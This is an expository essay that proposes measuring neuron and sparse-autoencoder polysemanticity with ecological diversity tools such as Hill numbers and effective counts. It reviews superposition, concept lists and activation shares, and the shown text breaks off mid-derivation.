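# Measuring polysemanticity with the mathematics of ecological diversity

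## Neurons that respond to many things, and how ecologists count species

A part of a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Such parts have no short description, which hinders mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. Ecologists face a similar problem when they measure how varied a forest is, because some species are rare, some are closely related and some never turn up in the survey. They have developed mathematics for this over several decades. Researchers have tried only parts of it on neural networks so far, and it is still unknown whether it gives a valid count of the things a neuron responds to.

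A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is large. A layer of 512 neurons turns each input into 512 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

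A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, where weights can be negative. A single neuron is the simplest case, with all the weight on one neuron. A feature is a direction that stands for one concept, meaning one kind of input or content, such as the colour blue or text in Arabic script, though it is hard to define what counts as one concept. The idea that networks store concepts as directions is a hypothesis. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

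Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The neuron, labelled 4e:55, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was responding to something cats and cars share, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to increase the neuron's activation. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. Language models have such neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

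The same can happen in any component, meaning any part of a network whose response can be recorded, such as an attention head. A component that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. To count as polysemantic, a component must respond to concepts that are unrelated. A neuron that fires for both "financial bank" and "river bank" looks polysemantic, but it may be responding to the written word, before the network distinguishes the word's meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) finds that most neurons shared by two senses of a word respond to the written word in this way.

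### One component, or a whole layer

InceptionV1 also contains the classic example of superposition. In one of its middle layers, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector, a neuron that fires when there are wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two, so the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

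A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap, and reading one picks up a little of the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that superposition works only if the network can tolerate some of this interference and the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

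If a layer has more features than neurons, at least one neuron has to take part in two of them, so superposition implies polysemanticity. The reverse does not follow, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when the features do not outnumber the neurons, as in work by Lecomte and others that Barez and colleagues cite. Writers often overlook this. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) overstate the link in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* when they call the polysemanticity of neurons "a direct consequence of superposition". Polysemanticity can be observed in a single component, whereas superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and testing it requires some knowledge of the layer's feature directions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

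That can happen in at least three ways. The simplest is that the features lie at an angle to the neurons' axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two features that each lie on the axis of one neuron and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. One neuron now has a value of 0.71 whichever feature is present, and the other has a value of 0.71 for one feature and −0.71 for the other. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the features are still at right angles, so they don't overlap and rotating back recovers them fully. Ordinary arithmetic can produce something similar. A network can multiply *x* by *y* through the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, with some neurons built on the sum and others on the difference. Someone who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would find a neuron that fires for either, and might call it polysemantic, although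 there are only two quantities in a two-dimensional space.

Features can also be non-linear, so that no direction represents the concept. A network could in principle use weak activation of a neuron for one concept and strong activation of the same neuron for an unrelated one. The neuron would respond to both concepts, but there would be no pair of overlapping directions. It is unclear how common such schemes are. Barez and colleagues list several published cases of representations that a set of directions describes badly, along with plenty of evidence that simple linear methods often work.

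The remaining way is composition, where the meaning lies in the whole pattern of activity. Three neurons that are each either on or off can distinguish eight unrelated items, just as three binary digits can count from zero to seven. Each neuron is then on for four of the eight items. But the patterns can't be combined by addition, because the sum of two items' patterns would match neither item, or would match some third item. Theorists use codes like this to prove how much a network of a given size could store. Training probably does not produce such pure versions, though a network that has to memorise a lot of arbitrary data might come close.

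Training can favor a polysemantic neuron even when nothing forces it to, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has one neuron that either fires or does not, and the data contain four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. Language models train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct word shrinks. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's next word perfectly but splits its probability among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The group had hoped to get clean neurons by building networks free of superposition, but gave up the plan after considerable effort.

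### Sparse autoencoders

What they turned to was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that one trains on the activations of the first. It takes a layer's activation vector *x* and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction **d** and an activation *z* that changes from input to input and is zero most of the time. The rebuilt vector is *x̂* = *b* + *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …, where *b* is a constant offset, and training adjusts the dictionary so as to make this quantity small:

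loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with every active latent, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Designers usually fix the directions at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every *z* and stretching every **d** to match, without making the SAE any sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

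The superposition hypothesis gives one reason to treat latents as candidate features. If a layer holds many sparse features along overlapping directions, thousands of feature values can be recovered from 512 numbers only because nearly all of those values are zero on any one input. An SAE looks for this kind of sparse solution. There is also direct evidence that latents are cleaner than neurons. One latent in the 4,096-entry dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity follows this latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Latents are still only candidates, however. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same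 data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, and latents that look interpretable can appear even where there was no superposition to undo.

### Why a number would help

Calling a latent "cleaner" than a neuron means comparing how polysemantic they are, but the usual definition of polysemanticity does not measure degree. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each drive it to a large activation and if changing those activations alters the model's behaviour on both. This definition includes a causal test that many looser ones omit, but it does not distinguish a neuron with two meanings from one with two hundred.

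The number of meanings a neuron has makes a large difference to someone tracing a network's computations. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. If each neuron had two meanings, it would amount to four. Researchers also need to compare layers. Sawant and Krejčí describe monosemantic and polysemantic neurons side by side in the same layer, and cite probing work in which early layers of language models rely on polysemantic neurons while more specialised ones appear in the middle layers. Measuring how much two layers differ requires a quantity that means the same thing in both.

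The need is clearest with SAEs, where researchers have to decide whether one dictionary is better than another. Bricken and colleagues first tried a measure from information theory, reasoning that the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. The measure did not generally agree with how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. They then relied on a combination of inspecting latents by hand, checking how often each one fires, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers, and wrote that better metrics would be very helpful.

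### Two woods

Suppose two woods each have a hundred trees of the same four species. The mixed wood has 25 each of oak, beech, ash and holly, while the oak wood has 97 oaks and one of each of the others. Both have the same number of species, which ecologists call richness, but anyone who walked through them would say the mixed wood was more varied. If you pick a tree at random and then pick again from all hundred, the two picks will be different species three times in four in the mixed wood, but only about one time in seventeen in the oak wood.

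The same example can be applied to neurons, though this is an analogy and not a published result. A concept corresponds to a species, and the fraction of the neuron's total response that belongs to the concept corresponds to the species' fraction of the trees. A neuron whose response is half to cat faces and half to car fronts is like the mixed wood. One whose response is 97 percent to cat faces, with the rest spread over three other things, is like the oak wood, yet a plain count would rate it the more polysemantic of the two, with four concepts against two. Unequal abundance causes this problem even for the good latents. Nearly a fifth of the tokens that activate the Arabic latent are not Arabic, though most of them activate it only weakly, and a count that included every stray response would put it in the same class as 4e:55. Ecologists deal with this by using a family of formulas that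 give rare species less weight and let the user choose how much less.

Suppose someone replants the mixed wood with four kinds of willow, again 25 of each. The number of species and their balance stay the same, but the wood loses much of its variety because the species are so similar. Similarity also makes it hard to count the concepts that 4e:55 responds to. Cat faces and cat legs are more closely related to each other than either is to the front of a car, so it is unclear whether the neuron responds to three concepts, two, or something in between. In SAEs, the problem grows with the size of the dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how larger dictionaries split broad concepts into many narrow latents, often just more selective versions of latents that a smaller dictionary already had. Counting latents as wholly distinct would therefore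 give more concepts for the same layer each time someone trained a bigger SAE on it.

Both examples also assume that someone has looked at every tree. Real surveys cover only part of a forest and miss some of the rare species, so their counts tend to be too low. Longer surveys find more species, which makes two counts hard to compare unless the surveys took the same effort. Incomplete sampling is at least as serious for networks, because researchers judge a component from the inputs they happen to run through it, and often only from the few that activate it most. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, but still allowed that some rare second kind of input might activate them. At 0.13 percent of the text, Arabic would be missing from about 27 percent of samples of a thousand independently drawn tokens. A concept ten times rarer would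 be missing from 88 percent of them.

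## What counts as a concept, an individual and a sample

Applying an ecologist's species count to a neuron requires spelling out assumptions that hardly need stating in a forest. They can be written as an argument with four premises. The wording is a reconstruction and doesn't come from any single paper.

1. There is a list of concepts at a fixed grain, which settles whether cat faces and cat legs are one entry or two.
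2. The component's response divides into shares, one per concept, that add up to one.
3. A count based on those shares should obey certain rules, such as the replication principle, by which pooling *k* equally large and equally diverse groups with nothing in common multiplies the count by *k*.
4. The inputs that someone has examined represent the inputs that nobody has.

If all four hold, the component has an effective number of concepts, which can be found by arithmetic. Theorems in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book by the mathematician Tom Leinster, show that only one family of formulas, the Hill numbers, satisfies the rules. But the theorems start from a finished list of shares. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) treats this as a weakness of Hill numbers outside ecology, because the user must already know how common each species is. Trees are separate objects and botanists agree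 on most of their names, but in a network someone has to choose what corresponds to a species and what corresponds to a tree.

### Labels that people supply

The four main candidates for the species are labels that people give to inputs, clusters of the inputs that activate a component, SAE latents, and directions known in advance because a researcher built them in. Labels and clusters sort the inputs, while latents and directions sort what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly distinguishes the content of a representation from its vehicle, the internal part that carries the content, and points out that researchers use "feature" for both.

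Class labels are the simplest choice of concept. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) used datasets in which every text already has a class, such as news articles sorted into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They called a neuron polysemantic if it ranked among the 30 percent most active neurons for more than one class. On IMDB, which has two classes, the top neurons for the two classes in GPT-2 overlapped by more than 60 percent, where chance would give about 30. But both classes consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responded only to talk about films would rank high for both and look polysemantic. And with only two classes, no neuron could score above two.

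Labels also fail when a network uses a concept that nobody has put on the list. One example from forum discussion is a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas. A researcher who has never studied thermodynamics sees the direction's activation rise both when the gas warms up and when two separate gases mix, and concludes that the direction is polysemantic. The researcher counts two concepts, but would count one if entropy were on the list.

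Any neuron could be made to count as representing a single concept this way, since someone could also add "cat or car front" to the list. But if the direction tracks entropy, heating and mixing should raise the activation along it equally whenever they raise the entropy equally. The activation should also rise when the gas expands into a vacuum, which the researcher had not thought of trying. "Cat or car front" gives no similar predictions about the InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55. A reasonable test for a new entry is therefore whether it predicts responses other than the ones that suggested it.

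### One word with two meanings

A list of concepts can also be incomplete if it contains meanings but not words. A language model starts from the same word vector for "bank" in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers, and its layers add information from the surrounding words only gradually. A neuron may therefore detect the word in either sense. A researcher who has sorted the sentences by meaning will record two unrelated concepts for that neuron, and may conclude that the network put both in one neuron for lack of space.

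In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa used a two-by-two design to measure how much of the overlap in neuron activations comes from the word and how much from its meaning. They paired sentences whose target words were the same or different and had the same or different meanings. One pair might use "bank" twice in the financial sense, another "bank" once in the financial sense and once for the side of a river, a third two synonyms, and a fourth two unrelated words. The sentences came from SemCor, a corpus in which people have tagged words with dictionary senses, and covered 407 nouns and verbs, 251 of which had a usable synonym. For each sentence, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the target word, then compared the two patterns in each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for patterns at right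 angles.

They ran this on nine models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2-70B with 70 billion. In all nine, the same word with different meanings gave more similar patterns than different words with the same meaning. The averages for LLaMA-2-70B were 0.117 and 0.076. They expressed the gap as a ratio:

*R* = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

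In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In ELECTRA, another small model, the ratio dropped to 0.25 halfway through but rose to 0.54 by the end.

If the word adds *W* to the similarity and the meaning adds *M*, then *R* = (*W* − *M*)/(*W* + *M*), which is zero when they contribute equally. The fraction of the overlap that comes from the word is therefore (1 + *R*)/2, not *R* itself. By this conversion, which the paper does not make, the word accounts for about 87 percent of the overlap in GPT-2's first layer and 65 percent in its last. The conversion assumes that the two contributions add up, with no interaction between them. Ait Hou and Hwa put the interaction below 0.04 in every model, which is small compared with GPT-2's average gap of 0.119 but about as large as the gap in LLaMA-2-70B. The ordering of the four conditions doesn't depend on this assumption.

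Part of the effect is present before the network has computed anything, since the same ratio is 0.71 for GPT-2's raw word vectors. Ait Hou and Hwa stress that the first layer exceeds this baseline in every model that reads from left to right, but the margin is only 0.02 or 0.03 in five of those six models, and the first layer falls below the baseline in BERT and ELECTRA. Most of the effect in early layers therefore looks like a property of the input.

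They also examined individual neurons. They called a neuron sense-blind if its average activations on a word's two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation, and sense-selective if they differed by more than two. Fewer than one percent of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective. As a check, they used no sense labels to pick out neurons that fire reliably for a given word, and 67 percent of these were sense-blind. When they switched off the neurons selective for one sense, by fixing them at their average activation, GPT-2 became worse at predicting text that used the word in that sense, but its predictions for the other sense hardly changed. Switching off the same number of sense-blind neurons made little difference to either.

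SAEs have the same problem. Of the latents active for an ambiguous word, 18 to 32 percent were sense-blind in GPT-2 and 19 to 36 percent in Pythia-410M, and a dictionary four times as large did not help. These figures are best read as upper limits on the share of latents that detect words, because a latent for "noun" would also count as sense-blind. One sense-blind latent behaved the same way for both senses of 232 words and fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs. A latent that fires so often can hardly identify a word, though Ait Hou and Hwa describe it as encoding lexical form.

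Some neurons appear polysemantic because they respond to a written word, whichever of its meanings is intended. Among neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. This is not a general rate, because all the test inputs contained ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for word detectors, they reclassified 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's seventh layer and 10.4 percent on average across layers, so about nine in ten stayed flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The basic result also held on Wikipedia text, with 20 nouns and three of the models, so it is not specific to SemCor, whose texts date from the 1960s. A concept list can account for word detectors by including written words as separate entries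 alongside the meanings.

### Clusters, latents and known directions

Clustering needs no list of concepts drawn up in advance. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 text excerpts from the top one percent of a neuron's activations, turned each into a vector with a separate language model, and grouped the vectors into clusters, each of which counts as a concept. But the method always makes five clusters, so the simple count of concepts is five for every neuron, even a perfectly monosemantic one. Using more clusters isolated finer patterns but also split coherent ones. The clusters also depend on which texts the separate language model represents as similar. Texts about loans and texts about rivers would probably fall into different clusters, which would repeat the mistake about "bank".

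Looking only at the strongest activations also hides concepts. Earlier work found that 31 percent of neurons in an image network respond to unrelated concepts in their highest activation range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports about 85 percent across all activation ranges. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because in some of the weaker ranges the neurons did not seem to respond to any particular concept.

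SAE latents look like a better basis, since they come from the network's own activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, randomly chosen latents were markedly more interpretable and more specific than randomly chosen neurons, which typically fired in several unrelated contexts. But for latents to serve as species, the dictionary has to be complete and its entries have to be indivisible. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both requirements in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Their simplest illustration is a world of three colours and three shapes. A small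 dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs one active latent instead of two.

The best case for a fixed list comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* entries from some dictionary, then, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can represent the vectors with fewer entries per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2*K* entries for some inputs. They then tested predictions of this assumption on real models. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70 percent of the directions had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different text, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched, compared with a median of one percent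 for principal components, an older method that doesn't look for sparse solutions. Both models tested turn whole texts into vectors, so the evidence about neurons inside a chatbot is indirect.

The theorem and the coloured shapes are compatible, because the shapes don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that every combination of *K* features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. But no shape is both red and blue, and if each property is either present or absent, "blue" and "square" always appear in the same proportion, so a single "blue square" direction captures the pair exactly. Premise 1 therefore depends on how freely concepts in real text combine, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when someone edits a text, the change in the set of active latents does not match the change in meaning as people judge it. Peng and colleagues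 themselves describe a latent in one of their smaller SAEs that responds to mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Their largest SAE assigns these to different latents.

Retraining also changes the list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE reappeared when they changed just the random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. The latents that almost never reappeared fired less often and mattered little for reconstruction. If that holds generally, an unstable dictionary distorts a plain count of concepts more than a measure that gives rare concepts little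 weight.

Deciding whether a latent has reappeared in a second SAE requires a criterion. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together. Matching latents by direction can therefore produce a different list of species from the same pair of SAEs than matching them by activation.

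Known directions avoid these difficulties, but they are available only in small artificial networks or synthetic data. There they can be used to check the other choices, which can fail the test. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from known features confined to a few dimensions. Their SAEs found the right region of the space, but the individual latents did not line up with the features. The features a designer lists may also differ from the ones the network uses, as with the network that multiplies *x* by *y* through their sum and difference.

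### What to measure in place of trees

A species' share of a wood is its number of trees divided by the total, but an activation is an amount, more like a weight of timber than a number of trees. The diversity formulas also work with amounts. Morrison (2026), in *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity*, applies them to the sizes of the contributions that genetic variants make to a trait, where there are no individuals to count. Even when the list of concepts is settled, we still have to choose which amount to use.

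Three of the usual ways to compute a concept's share fit one formula. Each concept gets a sum, over the inputs that contain it, of the size of the component's activation raised to a power *s*. The concept's share is its sum divided by the total of these sums over all concepts. Setting *s* = 0 (and counting only inputs on which the component fires) gives shares of firing frequency, *s* = 1 gives shares of total activation, and *s* = 2 gives shares of squared activation.

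Suppose concept A activates a neuron on 1 percent of tokens at strength 10, and concept B activates it on 10 percent of tokens at strength 1. The last column gives the probability that two random draws, weighted by share, pick different concepts.

| Measure | A | B | A : B | Share of A | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 : 10 | 9% | 17% |
| Total activation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 : 1 | 50% | 50% |
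| Squared activation | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 : 1 | 91% | 17% |

Depending on the measure, the same neuron is nearly monosemantic for B, evenly split between A and B, or nearly monosemantic for A. Frequency and squared activation give the same diversity because diversity formulas don't depend on which concept has which share. Two researchers could therefore agree on a neuron's diversity but disagree about which concept it mostly represents.

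Such differences in strength do occur, but they are usually smaller. Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's activations for different classes of text form separate bell-shaped distributions, with limited overlap among the most active neurons. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports instead that a neuron's clusters of concepts overlap across its whole range of activation. The choice of *s* matters less when this overlap is greater.

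Frequency is useful to someone who sees the neuron fire and wants to guess why. It requires a threshold for firing, which is naturally zero for a ReLU neuron or an SAE latent but arbitrary for a component whose activation is almost never exactly zero. Squared activation suits reconstruction, where errors are squared distances. Suvorikova and colleagues use it to weight the latents of a whole dictionary, which is a published precedent for such shares across a layer, though not within one neuron.

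A fourth option is to measure a concept's share by the neuron's effect on the output. Under a definition that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Activity and effect often don't go together. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents which capture patterns in the input rarely have an understandable effect on the output, and *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) found that many strongly active latents have little or no influence on it. In three of the four types of SAE that *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) covers, latents that fired rarely were more likely to have a causal effect. In the fourth type, TopK, which keeps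 a fixed number of latents active, the relation was strongly reversed.

Within a single neuron, causal shares can differ from activation shares only because later layers treat the same signal differently in different contexts. The neuron's output is its activation multiplied by fixed weights, whichever concept activated it. If the rest of the network were linear, the neuron's effect would be proportional to its activation, and causal shares would equal shares of total activation (or of squared activation, if the effect is squared). *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites work in which the effects of interventions varied between prompts and sometimes ran against the intended direction. A causal share is therefore an average over contexts, in which opposing effects can cancel out.

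### Responses that do not divide like a wood

Species counts are never negative, but many neurons have negative activations. In the gated neurons of recent language models, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through a function similar to ReLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that such a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so it can add its output weights to the model's running total or subtract them. If a neuron averages +3 on one concept and −2 on an equally common one, the signed total is 1, and the two concepts' shares of it are 300 percent and −200 percent.

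The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly a convention. Flipping the signs of one set of input weights and of the output weights reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's effect on the network unchanged. Counting only positive responses, as Kopf and colleagues do, would therefore give a different set of concepts for a network that computes exactly the same thing. Using absolute or squared activations avoids this. Another option is to treat the positive and negative sides as two components, which keeps the information that they push the output in opposite directions.

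A tree also belongs to one species, whereas a text contains several concepts at once. Peng and colleagues give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which involves tennis, two players, a final, England and a decisive win. Suppose that concepts A and B each add 2 to a ReLU neuron's sum, and a constant subtracts 3. Neither concept alone makes the neuron fire, but together they give an activation of 1. Removing either one removes the whole response, so each could be credited with 100 percent of it. Squaring makes credit hard to divide even without the constant. If A contributes 4 and B contributes 2, the square of the sum is 36, but the separate squares add up to only 20, and the other 16 belongs to neither concept alone. An analyst can split the remainder equally or treat "A with B" as a separate species, which raises the question of the blue squares again. Both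 are conventions, and they matter little for a neuron whose concepts rarely appear together, like cats and car fronts, but a good deal for one whose concepts usually do.

The shares also depend on the corpus. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to two concepts. If the concepts are equally common in the corpus, two random draws from the neuron's response will be different concepts half the time. If one concept is 100 times more common, the shares are about 99 percent and 1 percent, and the same neuron yields different concepts only about 2 percent of the time.

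A concept's share of a latent's firings can depend heavily on how common the concept is in the corpus. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the text that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the Arabic latent they studied. The latent was therefore about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic one. At the same rates, Arabic's share of the firings would fall to 4 percent in a corpus where Arabic was 100 times rarer, and rise to 99.97 percent in a corpus that was half Arabic.

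The corpus can change what a component seems to represent as well as how much. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most activated one neuron suggested a different simple concept in each of three datasets. The definition of one draw from the corpus also matters. A long article about Arabic grammar supplies thousands of tokens but only one independent choice of topic, so Suvorikova and colleagues use whole documents as their unit of sampling.

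One remedy is equal exposure, in which the analyst shows the component the same number of inputs for each concept and compares the average responses. The shares then describe what the component can respond to, whereas shares from ordinary text describe what it does in use. But equal exposure requires a complete list of concepts at the start, and it gives a concept that appears once in a billion words the same weight as one that appears on every page.

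Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for a neuron's concepts without running any text through the model. They split the neuron's weights into directions that each favour a small set of words. In one layer of Llama 3.1, 71 percent of the resulting descriptions picked out text that activated the neuron more than neutral text did, compared with 49 percent for the better of two methods based on SAEs. The method gives a list of concepts but not each concept's share, and the length of the list again depends partly on a setting, here the number of searches run on each set of weights, which was 50.

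## Hill numbers and the effective number of concepts

Once we have divided a component's response into shares, we need a formula to turn them into a count. Ecologists argued for decades over which formula to use, and one critic doubted that there was anything to measure.

By the late 1960s ecologists had many diversity indices, and they used "diversity" to mean the number of species, the number of species per area, or Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Stuart Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, complained that the term "conveys no information other than 'something to do with community structure'". He also objected that a typical index combines the number of species with the evenness of their abundances, with no objective way to decide how much each should count. Two reasonable indices could therefore rank the same two communities in opposite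 orders. Hurlbert concluded that communities can't be ranked on a single scale of diversity. He wanted ecologists to drop the word and report quantities with a direct biological meaning, such as the probability that two individuals that meet belong to different species.

That probability is hard to interpret when it is high. Hurlbert noted that 2, 10 and 100 equally common species give 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, so going from 10 species to 100 adds only 0.09. For convenience, he suggested converting the probability to the number of equally common species that would produce it, so 0.99 becomes 100. Two years later, Mark Hill's *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) placed this measure, Shannon entropy and the number of species on one continuum. Each gives an effective number of species, and they differ only in how much weight they give to rare species.

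The ecologist Lou Jost used the same conversion to answer Hurlbert. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2006), he argued that ecologists had confused diversity with its indices. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, but an engineer who used the radius in place of the volume would get dangerous results. Likewise, most people would call a community of sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as one of eight, yet their Shannon entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Jost works out the index for *D* equally common species, sets it equal to the observed value and solves for *D*. The entropy of *D* equally common species is ln *D* in nats, so an entropy of *H* becomes e^*H*. Hurlbert's probability is 1 − 1/*D*, so a value of *x* becomes 1/(1 − *x*). For a given *q*, every index that depends only on the sum of the shares, each raised to the power *q*, leads to the same formula for *D*.

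*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing consensus among ecologists around this formula. Natural language processing still uses about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Some researchers disagree with the consensus. Jost called the converted values "true diversities", and Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008) replied in *Is there a "true" diversity?* that the values are not what the name suggests.

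### An average of rarities

If a concept has share *p*, call 1/*p* its rarity, so that a concept with a hundredth of a neuron's response has a rarity of 100. As Leinster explains, a Hill number is an average of these rarities, in which each concept counts in proportion to its share. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, puts it the other way round, as the inverse of an average share. The order *q* settles which kind of average to take. One raises each rarity to the power 1 − *q*, averages the results, and then undoes the power:

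D_q = (p₁(1/p₁)^(1−q) + … + pₙ(1/pₙ)^(1−q))^(1/(1−q)) = (p₁^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum covers only concepts with a share above zero. If *n* concepts have equal shares, each has a rarity of *n*, so the average is also *n* at every order. That is why the result is called an effective number. A neuron with a value of 3.4 is slightly more diverse, at that order, than one with three wholly distinct concepts in equal shares.

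At order 0, each term is a share raised to the power zero, so it equals 1. The sum is therefore the number of concepts, and the Hill number equals the richness.

The formula is undefined at order 1, because the exponent 1/(1 − *q*) divides by zero, but it has a limit as *q* approaches 1. The logarithm of the Hill number is ln(p₁^q + … + pₙ^q) divided by 1 − *q*. As *q* approaches 1, the sum inside the logarithm approaches 1, so the numerator and denominator both approach zero, and the limit is the ratio of their slopes at *q* = 1. The numerator has slope p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ and the denominator has slope −1. The logarithm of the Hill number is therefore −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ), which is the Shannon entropy *H*, and the Hill number is e^*H*. Jost singles out this order because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency, whereas lower orders favour rare species and higher orders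 favour common ones. It is also the order that researchers have applied to SAE latents.

The Hill number of order 2 is 1/(p₁² + … + pₙ²), which ecologists call the inverse Simpson index and physicists call the participation ratio. The sum of squares is the probability that two random draws from the response belong to the same concept, so the Hill number is the average number of pairs needed to get a match. In the mixed wood of four equally common species, two picks match one time in four, so the Hill number is 4.

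As *q* grows without limit, the Hill number comes to depend only on the largest share, *m*. The sum of powers is at least m^q and at most *n* times m^q. When both bounds are raised to the power 1/(1 − *q*), the factor *n* becomes a term that approaches 1, and m^q becomes a term that approaches 1/*m*. The Hill number of order infinity is therefore 1/*m*.

### Two neurons that change places

The Hill number of a given neuron never rises as *q* increases. Leinster derives this from a general inequality between averages, but there is also a direct argument. Let A(q) be the logarithm of p₁^q + … + pₙ^q. At *q* = 1 the shares add up to one, so A(1) = 0, and

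ln D_q = −(A(q) − A(1))/(q − 1)

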